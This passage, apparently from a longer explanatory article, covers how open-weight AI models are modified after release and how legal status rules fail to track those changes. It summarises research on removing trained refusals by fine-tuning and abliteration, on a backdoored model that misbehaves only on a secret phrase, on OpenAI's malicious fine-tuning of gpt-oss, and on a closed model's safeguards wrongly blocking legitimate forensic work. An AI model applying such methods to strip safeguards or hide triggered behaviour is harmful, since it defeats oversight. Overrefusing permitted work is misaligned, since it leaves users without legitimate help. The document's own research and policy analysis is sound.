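# Dual-use capabilities added to AI models after release, and rules that depend on a status nobody can see

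## How models change after release, and what a legal status is

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, such as drafting text, writing software or answering questions about chemistry, and companies can build it into many products. After its developer releases it, other people can change what it can do by training it further, removing the measures that make it refuse harmful requests, or connecting it to software and data that the developer never tried it with. Some of these changes give the model a hazardous use that it did not have before. Laws on AI safety and on exports often attach duties to a model's category, or legal status, which depends on facts such as how much computation went into its training. A copy of the model gives little or no sign of those facts, so regulators, cloud companies and users may be unable to tell which rules cover it.

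### Weights, and who holds them

Current models are large networks of simple calculating units. Each connection between two units has a strength, which is a number called a weight. During training, a program feeds the network examples and adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides training into two main stages. Pre-training runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and gives the model broad knowledge. Post-training refines the model, partly through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data or tasks. Developers also use this stage to train the model to refuse certain requests.

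Training a model produces a file of numbers, called weights. Anyone who has the file and suitable hardware can run the model or continue training it from where the developer stopped. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, while customising an existing one takes much less knowledge, money and computing power, as the NTIA, a US government agency for telecommunications policy, pointed out in a 2024 report on openly available weights.

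The developer of a hosted model keeps the file on its own servers and lets customers send requests over the internet. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026), the developer can then watch how people use the model, limit the number of requests, cut off a customer, update the safeguards, investigate abuse and withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file for anyone to download, and has none of these powers over downloaded copies. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compares a model to a helper that some companies let people take home, while others control every contact with it. Deleting the file from a download site does not delete the copies people already have. In 2023, Mistral AI released its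 model Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol designed so that no single party can control it.

The two arrangements overlap somewhat. Some developers let customers fine-tune a hosted model through its interface, and researchers have stripped safeguards this way, although the provider can detect the change and revoke access. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) notes that an open-weight model can also run in the cloud, on the machines of an "inference provider". That company can then see some of the use that the original developer cannot. "Open-weight" also differs from "open source", because most public releases include the weights but not the training data or training code, and some come with a licence that restricts how people may use them.

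### Three routes to a hazardous use

Further training changes a model's weights. A downstream modifier, meaning someone other than the original provider who changes a released model, trains the model on examples from a chosen field until it does better on them. The modifier can also leave the original weights unchanged. Low-rank adaptation, a popular method, freezes them and trains a small additional set, called an adapter, that attaches to the model. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, count the adapter as part of the model because its weights come from training and it does nothing on its own. A modifier can also merge the weights of several models, or train one model on the answers of a stronger one, which can be a hosted model whose weights the modifier has never seen.

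How hard a safeguard is to remove depends on where it sits. A filter that screens requests and answers is a separate program, so a person who runs the weights at home can leave it out. Trained refusal is in the weights themselves, so removing it means editing them. This can be done by fine-tuning the model on examples in which it complies with harmful requests, or by "abliteration", which finds and deletes the internal pattern linked to refusal. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese organisations Concordia AI and Z.AI, warns that even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. A firm that adapts a model for customer service may therefore produce one that refuses less reliably, without ever finding out.

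Connecting a model to tools or data does not change its weights. Scaffolding, the software around a model, can give it a web browser, a memory and the ability to run programs, and can let it work through a long task in many steps. Retrieval software can search a private collection of documents and add the relevant passages to each request. Toh and Jain propose a five-level scale for the resulting autonomy, ranging from systems that only answer prompts to systems that can acquire resources, start further agents or alter their own deployment. Two systems with equal raw ability can pose very different risks if they are at opposite ends of this scale.

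This route matters legally because some laws regulate models and systems separately. Sun and colleagues define a model as the trained numbers plus the architecture needed to use them, and a system as one or more models with an interface and whatever else connects to it. Under these definitions, adding an adapter changes the model, while adding a browser, a stored instruction or a document collection changes only the system. A rule that covers only models therefore does not apply to those system changes.

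### New abilities and blocked abilities

Someone modifying a model that never learned how to make a certain toxin has to supply that knowledge, through training or retrieval. If the model learned the method and was later trained to refuse questions about it, the knowledge is still there and they only have to remove the refusal. Tse and colleagues use the term "safety gap" for the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards intact and the same model without them, and report evidence that the gap widens as models get larger. They regard filtering the training data as one of the most durable defences for open-weight models, since it stops the model from learning the material at all. Filtering does not protect against hazardous documents that someone gives the model later.

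An absent ability and a hidden one can look alike from outside. Methods meant to make a model forget have often hidden the knowledge without deleting it, so a model's failure to answer in a test does not prove that it lacks the ability.

The law may well treat them differently. Take a rule that covers any model "capable of" planning an attack on a computer network. If the rule counts everything that a determined tester could draw out of the weights, a model with a blocked ability was covered from the day of release. Stripping the safeguard makes the model more dangerous but does not change its legal status. If the rule counts only what the model does as supplied, whoever strips the safeguard moves the model into the category. Tse and colleagues favour the wider count for open-weight models and would assess the worst that a well-resourced actor could extract by fine-tuning. The case for this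 is practical, because nobody can recall the model for a second assessment. The drawback is that the original developer is held responsible for abilities that only other people would bring out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats it as unclear who should be accountable when somebody modifies an open-weight model for harm.

Legal texts also differ on what "dual-use" means. In export control, it describes goods with both civil and military uses, such as a machine tool that can shape car parts or missile parts. In writing on AI safety, it usually describes an ability that has legitimate uses but could also cause serious harm, military or not. Executive Order 14110, a 2023 US presidential order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, applied the term in this broader sense to models that could, for example, help non-experts make biological weapons or automatically find and exploit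 software flaws. The broader meaning applies here, except where an export rule requires the narrower one.

Dual-use capabilities have legitimate uses that matter in practice. When agents built by OpenAI broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, Hugging Face turned to open-weight models for part of its investigation. According to CBS News, the safeguards on leading closed models had blocked the necessary reverse engineering because they misclassified it as an attack.

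### Status rules and conduct rules

The ban on selling alcohol to customers below a certain age is a status rule. The shopkeeper's duty depends on a category the customer belongs to, so he has to find out the category before he can obey. The law against burglary is a conduct rule because it forbids an act, whether the burglar used a crowbar or a stolen key.

AI law contains both rules that depend on a model's status and rules that depend on conduct. The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of systemic-risk models, its category for the most capable general-purpose models, and nobody can apply those duties without first classifying the model. A ban on breaking into other people's computers applies whatever software the intruder used. Conduct rules also raise difficulties, notably over who is responsible. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers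 of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material. The court was judging an act, but it still had to decide whether the fault lay with the application or with the underlying model, and it found that parts of the application had drawn out the behaviour.

A model's legal status can depend on several kinds of facts, and someone who later obtains the model file can check some of them far more easily than others.

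- Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The EU presumes systemic risk above 10^25. A common estimate multiplies six by the number of weights and by the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. A model with 100 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens comes to 9 × 10^24, just under the line; with 20 trillion tokens it comes to 1.2 × 10^25, just over. The two files would be the same size, and neither contains the token count. Compute is also a coarse guide to ability, as Toh and Jain observe, since better algorithms get more out of the same number of operations.
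- Measured capability is an alternative ground in the EU. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, stress that any one of several conditions is enough for the classification. Whoever holds the weights can test them, but the score depends on elicitation, the effort put into drawing out the model's best performance.
- Intended purpose decides, for example, whether an AI system counts as high-risk in the EU. It lives in a provider's declarations and can change with every new owner, while the file stays identical.
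- The licence can matter because legislators may grant openly licensed models lighter duties. It is a text that accompanies the weights, and a person who uploads a copy can leave it out. The NTIA found that licence terms restricting use can be hard to enforce.
- The identity of the user matters in export control and in schemes that reserve the strongest models for vetted organisations. A company that hosts a model can ask its customers who they are. A downloaded file works for anybody.

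### A company, a stranger and a home server

Suppose a company releases an open-weight model, along with documents on its training and safety tests. A stranger downloads the model, fine-tunes it and tells nobody. A third person then gets the fine-tuned model and runs it on a home server.

The company knows how much compute it used but cannot see the stranger's copy. The stranger knows what he trained the model on, while the third person has only a file and the name the stranger gave it. A regulator can read the company's documents but has no service provider to ask about later changes. The third person needs no special skill, because capable teams can strip a model's safeguards and pass it on to ordinary users who could not have done the work themselves, as Tse and colleagues point out. They also note that the largest open-weight models need substantial computing power, so for now a home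 server suits smaller models or compressed ones. People who want to run the largest models will often rent machines from a cloud company.

Depending on the details, the law can fail to reach the home server for quite different reasons.

Suppose the company's model was a systemic-risk model, and the stranger changed so little that his version still legally counts as the same model. The status then still exists and the company's duties continue, but nobody downstream, including the third person and a cloud company renting him machines, can tell that the renamed file has that status. Better provenance, meaning a record or inference of which model the file came from and how, would help here.

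Suppose instead that the stranger's training went far enough to create a legally new model. In the EU, he may then become a provider himself if he places it on the market. Sun and colleagues draw this conclusion from the Act's definition of a provider and a recital on modified models. The modification has changed the status, but nobody has recorded the change. Tracing the file back to the company would now mislead an inspector, because the company's test results describe the model before it was modified. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) recommends that modifiers record a model's heritage, repeat safety tests after any fine-tuning and mark which earlier findings still hold. This would help careful firms, but a modifier with a hazardous purpose has every reason to skip it.

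A modification can also be dangerous without triggering any legal status. The stranger may have used very little compute on a model that was below every threshold, or the third person may have added only tools and a document collection. Sun and colleagues note that EU guidance leaves it uncertain whether certain modified models are unregulated. They discuss a proposal by the legal scholar Philipp Hacker and his co-author Matthias Holweg to sort modifications into substantial ones, including jailbreaking, and insubstantial ones, including retrieval and minor fine-tuning. They object that people would then argue about what counts as "substantial". Under the proposal, adding a document collection full of hazardous material would still be a minor change. Better tracing would not solve this problem, because an inspector with a complete history of the file would have no category to put it in and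 could only ask whether somebody had used it for an illegal act.

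## Experiments that retrain a released model

To find out what others could do with a released model, researchers test it, retrain it and run the same tests again. A higher score after retraining can mean that the model now answers questions it used to refuse, or that it has learned something new. The first of these experiments measured how much retraining reduced refusals. In later ones, researchers tried to add hazardous capabilities or to find out whether a developer can permanently keep them out.

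### Ten examples for twenty cents

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) retrained GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI hosted and let customers fine-tune, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, a small open-weight model from Meta. Both companies had put great effort into teaching these models to refuse harmful requests. Both models are now obsolete. The team wrote 330 harmful instructions covering 11 kinds of use that the two companies prohibited, and had GPT-4, a stronger model, grade every answer from 1 to 5. Their "harmfulness rate" is the share of answers that received the most harmful grade.

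Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples raised its rate of harmful responses from 1.8% to 88.8%, and cost less than $0.20 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Llama-2's rate rose from 0.3% to 50.0% with ten examples and to 80.3% with fifty. The developers had used thousands or even millions of examples to train the models to refuse, and the researchers concluded that such training makes fairly shallow changes to a model.

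OpenAI checked the data that customers uploaded, but the checks did not stop these runs. The researchers also wrote ten examples that contained nothing harmful and only taught the model to obey. Training on these examples brought GPT-3.5 Turbo to 87.3%.

The result that matters most for ordinary companies came when the team fine-tuned both models, without any bad intent, once on popular collections of everyday instructions. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% on one collection and from 4.5% to 23.9% on another. (The starting rates differ because each collection came with its own standing instructions to the model.) Llama-2's rate started below 1% in every case and ended between 12.1% and 18.8%. These increases were much smaller than those from the deliberate attacks.

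Mixing 100 examples of proper refusals with 100 harmful training examples reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses from 91.8% to 23.0%, which was still more than ten times the rate before retraining. A company that hosts a model can require this mix when customers retrain it, but nobody can require it of a person who has downloaded the weights.

Qi and colleagues also trained a version to misbehave only when a request contained a secret phrase. It misbehaved on 4.2% of requests in the standard test and on 63.3% when the phrase was added. An inspector who ran only the standard test would have seen a nearly normal model.

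All these figures measure how readily the models comply with harmful requests. The grade shows only whether an answer broke the companies' rules, and an answer could break them with advice that would never have worked. The danger from a compliant model depends on the knowledge it contains, and the models of 2023 contained far less than later ones.

### OpenAI attacks its own model

OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. The larger one has about 117 billion weights and runs on a single data-centre chip. Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected that an attacker would modify the released version, so before the release they retrained the larger model to be as dangerous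 as they could make it in biology and computer security.

The team imagined an attacker who could not build a comparable model from scratch but had technical skill, good training software, the means to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. To simulate this attacker, the team used OpenAI's in-house system for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns rewards.

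The procedure, which the researchers called "malicious fine-tuning", had two parts. The first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none, without reducing its general ability. The second trained it in the chosen field. In biology, the model learned to search the web while reasoning and practised on specialist material, including exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, where it was weakest compared with human experts. In computer security, it practised on "capture the flag" competition puzzles, in which the solver exploits a deliberately flawed program to find a hidden piece of text.

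For biology, the team compared the retrained model with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with a version of o3, a hosted OpenAI model, that did not refuse. For computer security, they compared it only with o3. The table combines their results with those in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which accompanied the release.

| Test | Human comparison | Retrained gpt-oss | Compared with o3 |
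|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions on creating biological threats | about 20% (experts) | above the experts | lower |
| Hands-on biological knowledge, multiple choice | 80% (experts' most common answers); 63% (a strong individual expert) | between the two | one point higher in the paper, lower in the model card |
| Mistakes in published lab procedures | 42% (median expert) | below the experts | lower |
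| Mistakes in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% (a strong individual expert) | below the experts | lower |
| Professional-level security puzzles | none measured | slightly above the original model, within the margin of error | 3 points lower |
| Attacks on a simulated network, without hints | none measured | 0% | equal, at 0% |

The original model scored zero on the long biology questions because it refused to answer them, so much of the apparent gain there came from unblocking an ability the model already had. The researchers attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding web browsing, and a smaller part to new biological skill.

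In computer security, neither change made much difference. The original gpt-oss had never refused the test tasks. The retrained version did not try to browse in 74% of its attempts, and browsing found something useful in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or dropping a promising approach too early. None of the other methods the team tried raised the score by more than four percentage points. The team also estimated that the model would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching a private copy of the software might accept that many failures, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably would not.

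The two OpenAI documents differ on some details. The paper reports that models made some progress on the simulated networks when given hints, but the model card reports no success even with hints. SecureBio, a non-profit that evaluates biological risks, also tested the retrained model. According to the paper, the model scored similarly to o3 on SecureBio's four automated tests and about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing. The card, which also covers SecureBio's longer tasks and manual probing, places it below o3 in reliability and depth. The paper used a near-final version of gpt-oss and the card used the released one, so small differences are to be expected. Some of the paper's margins of error are also several points wide, as Wallace and colleagues warn, so a ranking that depends on one or two points is weak evidence.

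### Why OpenAI released it, and what that assumes

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal policy on severe risks, has a "High" capability level. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, towards creating a known biological threat. The company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the experiments and concluded that gpt-oss stayed below High in both fields, even after the retraining. OpenAI also found that some existing open-weight model already came close to gpt-oss on most biology tests, and judged that the release would add little risk.

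METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method, as did SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. They made 22 recommendations in total. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers had marked as most urgent. It declined, for example, to apply stronger scaffolding to all the tests, because it had tried some and expected little further gain.

The study applied malicious fine-tuning only to gpt-oss, so its tests probably understated the worst-case abilities of the other open-weight models. This makes the claim that gpt-oss added little a cautious one, since the same training would presumably have made the other models more capable too. But the study did not establish how dangerous those models could become, and OpenAI was using their existence as a reason to release another model.

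The judgement also assumes a particular kind of attacker. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, according to the model card. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that is about $4 million, which is within the assumed attacker's budget. This attacker therefore mainly lacks the expertise and data to build such a model, and the money for failed attempts. A government programme or a large company might have all of these, but it could also train its own model, so the release would help it less. An attacker with more resources than the assumed one, but fewer than a government or large company, could both need gpt-oss and spend more on it than OpenAI did.

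Anyone who downloaded gpt-oss in August 2025 can still retrain it years later with better methods, better data and stronger models to learn from. As these improve, the finding that it stays below High will become less reliable. However, an attacker will prefer a newer open-weight model where one exists, so the finding that gpt-oss adds little will become more reliable.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a drawback to that second point. If every developer argues that its model is only slightly better than the last one released, a series of small, acceptable steps can bring open-weight models to a dangerous level. They therefore want developers to consider the absolute risk as well. They also expected that, at the pace of progress in 2025, even small open-weight models might reach High.

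*DRYLAB-Bench* (2026) tested models newer than those in the comparison on designing biological mutations, a task with biosecurity risks. Claude Fable 5, a hosted model, declined 87 of the 90 test items. Five other models, including the open-weight GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3, declined none. For tasks like these, an attacker using either open-weight model could skip the first part of malicious fine-tuning, which trains the model to stop refusing. The 2025 gpt-oss results don't show how much the second part, which trains for greater capability, would add to either model.

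### Keeping the knowledge out of the training data

Since refusal is so easy to remove, a developer can try to keep a model from learning dangerous knowledge in the first place. OpenAI partly did this for gpt-oss by filtering out hazardous material and roughly halving the amount of text from several collections related to biology. Wallace and colleagues then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability trained without the same reduction. The two did about equally well on biology. This was a weak test of filtering, because a model can still learn plenty of biology from the remaining text.

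In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran a much stricter experiment. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. One was trained on the full general dataset, and the others on the same data after software had removed documents that looked relevant to biological threats. The stricter filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the main training data. The other sent some of the suspect documents to a small classifier and restored those classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

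The test consisted of multiple-choice questions about biology that is harmless in itself but tends to go with hazardous knowledge. Such tests are easy to game, and always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The team discarded the questions that other models could answer without seeing the question, and added a harder version in which the model judged each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not drop.

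The researchers then attacked their own models by training them on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. An attack ran for 10,000 steps, each of which adjusted the weights once, and took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. Safeguards that developers add after the main training have usually failed within a few hundred steps, but the filtered models kept much of their resistance through all 10,000.

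The filtered models also withstood harmless fine-tuning, which had damaged refusals in the experiments by Qi and colleagues. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with "circuit breaking", a later-stage method that scrambles a model's internal processing of selected topics. Circuit breaking quickly lost its effect when the team trained the model on ordinary text, but the filtered models learned nothing hazardous from that text. This is the clearest practical advantage of filtering, since it protects the many firms that adapt a model without thinking about safety.

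Filtering gave much less protection when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer along with the question. The filtered models used the passage about as well as the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking did impair this ability, so the two methods complement each other. No combination of methods resisted retraining and a supplied passage together. The researchers point out that a person who can find the right passage with a search tool could also read it without the model, which limits how much help the model adds.

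The researchers also tried teaching the model false biology instead of only keeping it ignorant. This made little difference, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for attitudes. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were not consistently harder to turn to harmful use. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a filter can catch most of the documents containing a precise scientific fact because there are relatively few of them, whereas a model needs no precise knowledge to insult someone or comply with a bad request. If they are right, filtering can keep a model from learning a hazardous method but cannot make it refuse to discuss one.

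The researchers are cautious about the study's most notable number, 10,000 training steps. Anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run several thousand more at little extra cost, so 10,000 is no great barrier. They think good training data may be harder to get. This experiment drew on a harmless set of materials that had cost over $200,000, and hazardous material would require rarer expertise. But nobody has established how much data an attacker would need, and one seeking a single narrow method might need far less than a researcher testing a whole field.

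The models were small and deliberately undertrained. They had no training as chatbots and were less capable than other open-weight models of their size. It is an open question whether a model that can reason its way to missing facts would show the same resistance.

### Where filtering failed in a model of genomes

Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested filtering in a different kind of model, Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on genetic sequences as a language model is trained on text. Its developers had left out of the training data viruses that infect eukaryotes, organisms such as humans whose cells have a nucleus. In earlier tests, the model had predicted the behaviour of these viruses poorly, which seemed to show that the exclusion had worked.

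The team's framework, BioRiskEval, measures three abilities. The first is how well the model predicts the letters of a viral sequence, measured by "perplexity", where a lower value means better prediction. The second is how well the model's ranking of mutations by their effects matches laboratory measurements. The third is how well it predicts virulence, for which the team had data on only one virus. The last two scores are correlations, where 0 means no relation to the measurements and 1 means a perfect one.

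For the first ability, the researchers trained the version of Evo 2 with 7 billion weights on viruses and tested it on related viruses they had held back. When the held-back species had close relatives in the training data, less than one hour of training on one H100 chip was enough for the model to predict it as easily as the harmless sequences it had originally learned from. With more distant relatives, recovery was much harder. In one case, longer training lowered perplexity by about 20% but left it above the level for harmless sequences, and in another it brought no significant improvement.

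On mutations, about 29 chip-hours of training raised the correlation from 0.034 to 0.164. This nearly matched ESM 2, a protein model whose developers had not excluded these viruses. The team then fitted a probe, a simple statistical formula, to the internal signals of the model without fine-tuning it, and reached about 0.16. So the model had picked up relevant information despite the filter, and the usual way of testing its output had missed it. For virulence, a probe on the unmodified model reached 0.46.

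The team ran the same probes on Llama 3.1, a language model with no special training on genetic sequences. Evo 2 scored 53% higher on mutations and 77% higher on virulence, which implies that Llama scored roughly 0.10 and 0.26. Because the probes found some of the signal even in Llama, only the difference between the two models' scores can count as evidence of what Evo 2 had learned.

The experiments did not produce a tool for designing a pathogen. Wei and colleagues tested only one model. They call the correlations modest and say their findings do not show a real-world threat, but they present the results as a warning against relying on filtering alone.

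The two studies used similar amounts of computing, about 34 chip-hours for an attack on the filtered language models and 29 for the mutation training on Evo 2. The chips were of different types, but that can't explain so large a difference in outcome. A likelier explanation is that the models had to learn different kinds of things. The language test required specific facts, and a model trained without a fact can seldom infer it from related ones. Related organisms share genetic patterns, so a model may learn a good deal about the excluded sequences from the harmless ones. The results fit this explanation, since recovery was harder for more distant relatives. If so, a developer would gain very little by excluding a single species and more by excluding a broad group.

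The studies also used different standards. O'Brien and colleagues asked whether the filtered model could catch up on a broad examination, while Wei and colleagues set the easier test of matching another model that had itself scored low. An attacker can also get viral sequences from public databases, while good text on hazardous methods is scarcer. Both teams recommend filtering as one layer of protection among several, but they disagree about how much protection it can provide, and each has evidence only for its own type of model.

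### Tests that can only set a minimum

Retraining experiments can show that a modified model can reach at least a certain score, but they cannot rule out a higher one. The worst case is the highest score that any change within the modifier's budget could produce. Researchers try only a few of those changes, so the highest score they find may be well below the true maximum. Even if ten attacks fail, an eleventh might succeed.

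Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset was fairly small and included no real, previously unknown software flaws. They used simple scaffolding, though other researchers had improved models' performance by dividing work among several agents. They also did not continue the model's main training on the filtered documents, which could have restored knowledge that reinforcement learning does not supply. Tse and colleagues add that an attacker can also merge models or edit the weights directly, and that current safeguards typically fail across the range of such changes.

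A failed attack is still evidence about what other attackers could do. OpenAI had better training methods than almost any outsider in 2025, and in computer security several different approaches all stalled at about the same level. This makes it less likely that an ordinary attacker of the time could have done much better, though nobody can calculate how much less likely. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists rigorously estimating worst-case behaviour under realistic tampering as an unsolved problem. It also notes that leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only several months, so each estimate goes out of date quickly. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines why defences against malicious fine-tuning erode when the training continues.

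Even so, the worst-case tests that Tse and colleagues call for reveal more than tests of the model as supplied. Testing the model as supplied gives a much lower minimum estimate of capability, which was zero for gpt-oss on the long biology questions.

It is also uncertain how well test scores predict actual harm. In all four studies, models answered questions, solved puzzles or predicted sequences. No novice used a retrained model for laboratory work, and no one attacked a real company's network. A high score can overstate the danger because someone trying to make a biological weapon also has to obtain materials and handle them correctly, and a text model can give only limited help with that. The tests can also understate the danger if they leave out a step where the model is useful.

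If a law covers every model that someone could modify to reach a certain score, one successful experiment is enough to show that a model is covered. A failed experiment is weaker evidence, because it shows only that one team, with a limited budget, did not reach that score by the date of the test. A regulator who accepts it as proof that the model is not covered has to decide how long the proof stays valid, since the weights will still be in circulation after the methods improve.

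## Experiments that add tools to an unchanged model

Tools, better scaffolding and longer running time can all let a model achieve more without changing its weights or the training compute that the EU counts. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, say that scaffolding, like fine-tuning, can increase risk, sometimes by accident, when a legitimate improvement also helps with something harmful. They doubt that the original developer can foresee every such change. According to Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, the EU AI Act rests on a tacit assumption that models and systems have clear boundaries at deployment and that their risks stay fairly stable afterwards.

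### What the surrounding software does

A language model takes in text and produces text. On its own, it keeps no memory of earlier exchanges and cannot open a file or test its answer. Scaffolding is software that makes up for this by calling the model repeatedly. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes this as two loops. In the inner loop, the model writes a command, the software runs it and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes the next command, up to a fixed number of rounds. In the outer loop, the software clears the record and starts again, until the model solves the task or the attempts run out.

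Tools give a model information and abilities it lacks. A search engine supplies facts the model never learned, a calculator does arithmetic the model would get wrong, and a command line lets the model act on a computer.

Scaffolding controls the model's input at each step. It can split a job into parts, store notes or show the model its earlier mistakes. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so on long jobs the scaffolding may replace the older part of the record with a summary, a process engineers call compaction.

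With more running time, a model can go through more rounds, finding and correcting its mistakes, or make more attempts, trying different approaches. Extra attempts are useful only if someone can recognise the successful one. Wei and colleagues point out that this is usually easy in computer security, because the attacker either gets access or does not.

### Measuring an improvement in training compute

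Ten extra points on a mathematics test and ten extra points on a general knowledge test may represent very different amounts of improvement. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, December 2023) proposed a common unit, the "compute-equivalent gain", which is the factor by which a developer would have had to increase training compute to get the same improvement. If a model trained with C operations scores as well after enhancement as an unenhanced model of the same family trained with C′ operations, the gain is C′/C. An enhancement that does nothing has a gain of 1.

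Their estimate for Toolformer compares it with GPT-3, a much larger model. Toolformer is a small model taught to use a calculator, a search engine and three other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. Its original training took about 1.5 × 10^22 operations and GPT-3's took 3.1 × 10^23, so the gain was above 20. Toolformer showed no significant improvement on translation, although one of its tools was a translator, so the gain there was about 1.

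Toolformer's developers did fine-tune it, at about 0.1% of the original training compute. Other methods in the survey leave the weights alone:

| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of each run, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Putting solved examples in the request | about 2 to above 26, depending on the test | 5 to 50 times |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | above 9 on several tests, less on others | up to 10 times |
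| An agent that explores and revises several solutions | above 10 on a programming test | about 80 times |
| Generating 1,000 times as many candidate programs | above 100 on a programming test | about 1,000 times |

Most of the enhancements Davidson and colleagues surveyed had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Fine-tuning, where a method needed it, usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The increase in running cost ranged from nothing to a hundredfold or more. For a single user, even a hundredfold increase is small compared with the roughly $50 million of computing used to train GPT-4.

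With a gain of 5, a model trained with 2 × 10^24 operations would match, on that one task, an unenhanced model trained with 10^25, the EU's threshold. Its training compute for legal purposes would still be 2 × 10^24 operations.

The measure is rough. Davidson and colleagues relied entirely on other researchers' published results, which often gave only a lower bound, and they have little confidence in any single estimate. Researchers who invent an enhancement may also choose tests on which it does well. A very large gain can mean only that more training hardly helps on that test. One estimate for mathematics was 1.2 million, and Davidson and colleagues regard some of the very large figures as implausible. The measure is meaningless for some tasks, such as operating a laboratory robot, which a model without the right connections cannot do however much training it has had.

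Because later enhancements may add to a model's abilities, Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", with protective measures that start below the capability level considered dangerous.

### The same model at 62.7% and 99.9%

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by the ARC Prize foundation, measures how changing the software around one model affects its score. ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation runs, is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, in which the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. The report gives two scores for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, on the same day. The model scored 62.7% with one harness, the testers' term for this software, and 99.9% with another.

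The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model wrote. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and compacts long records. The two headline scores come from different reasoning settings, but the gap remains when the settings match. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the first harness and 98.6% with the second. At "high", two settings below the maximum, it scored 54.8% and 99.9%. The better run was also cheaper, at $18,817 against $26,098.

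With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning set to "none". TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* noted that this was 34 points above the best result in the Standard harness. The technology news site also admitted that it had compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, without mentioning that the older model had used the Standard harness. With both models in the Standard harness, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%.

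OpenAI had already investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's low score in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. After OpenAI fixed both problems, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI was reporting on its own product, but ARC Prize's later result for Astra points the same way.

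OpenAI trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, so the adapter may have removed a handicap more than it added an ability. Either way, if a law set its threshold at, say, 80% on such a test, whether Astra crossed it would depend on the harness. ARC Prize reports both scores because the Standard harness compares companies' models on equal terms, while the adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it. The higher score matters more for assessing danger, since a person misusing a model has no reason to choose the weaker set-up.

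ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of harmless puzzle games with fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize cautions that the games do not represent the complexity of the real world. The comparison shows that software alone can move a score by more than 35 points, but it does not measure the effect on a dangerous task.

### Thirty-six dollars of computing

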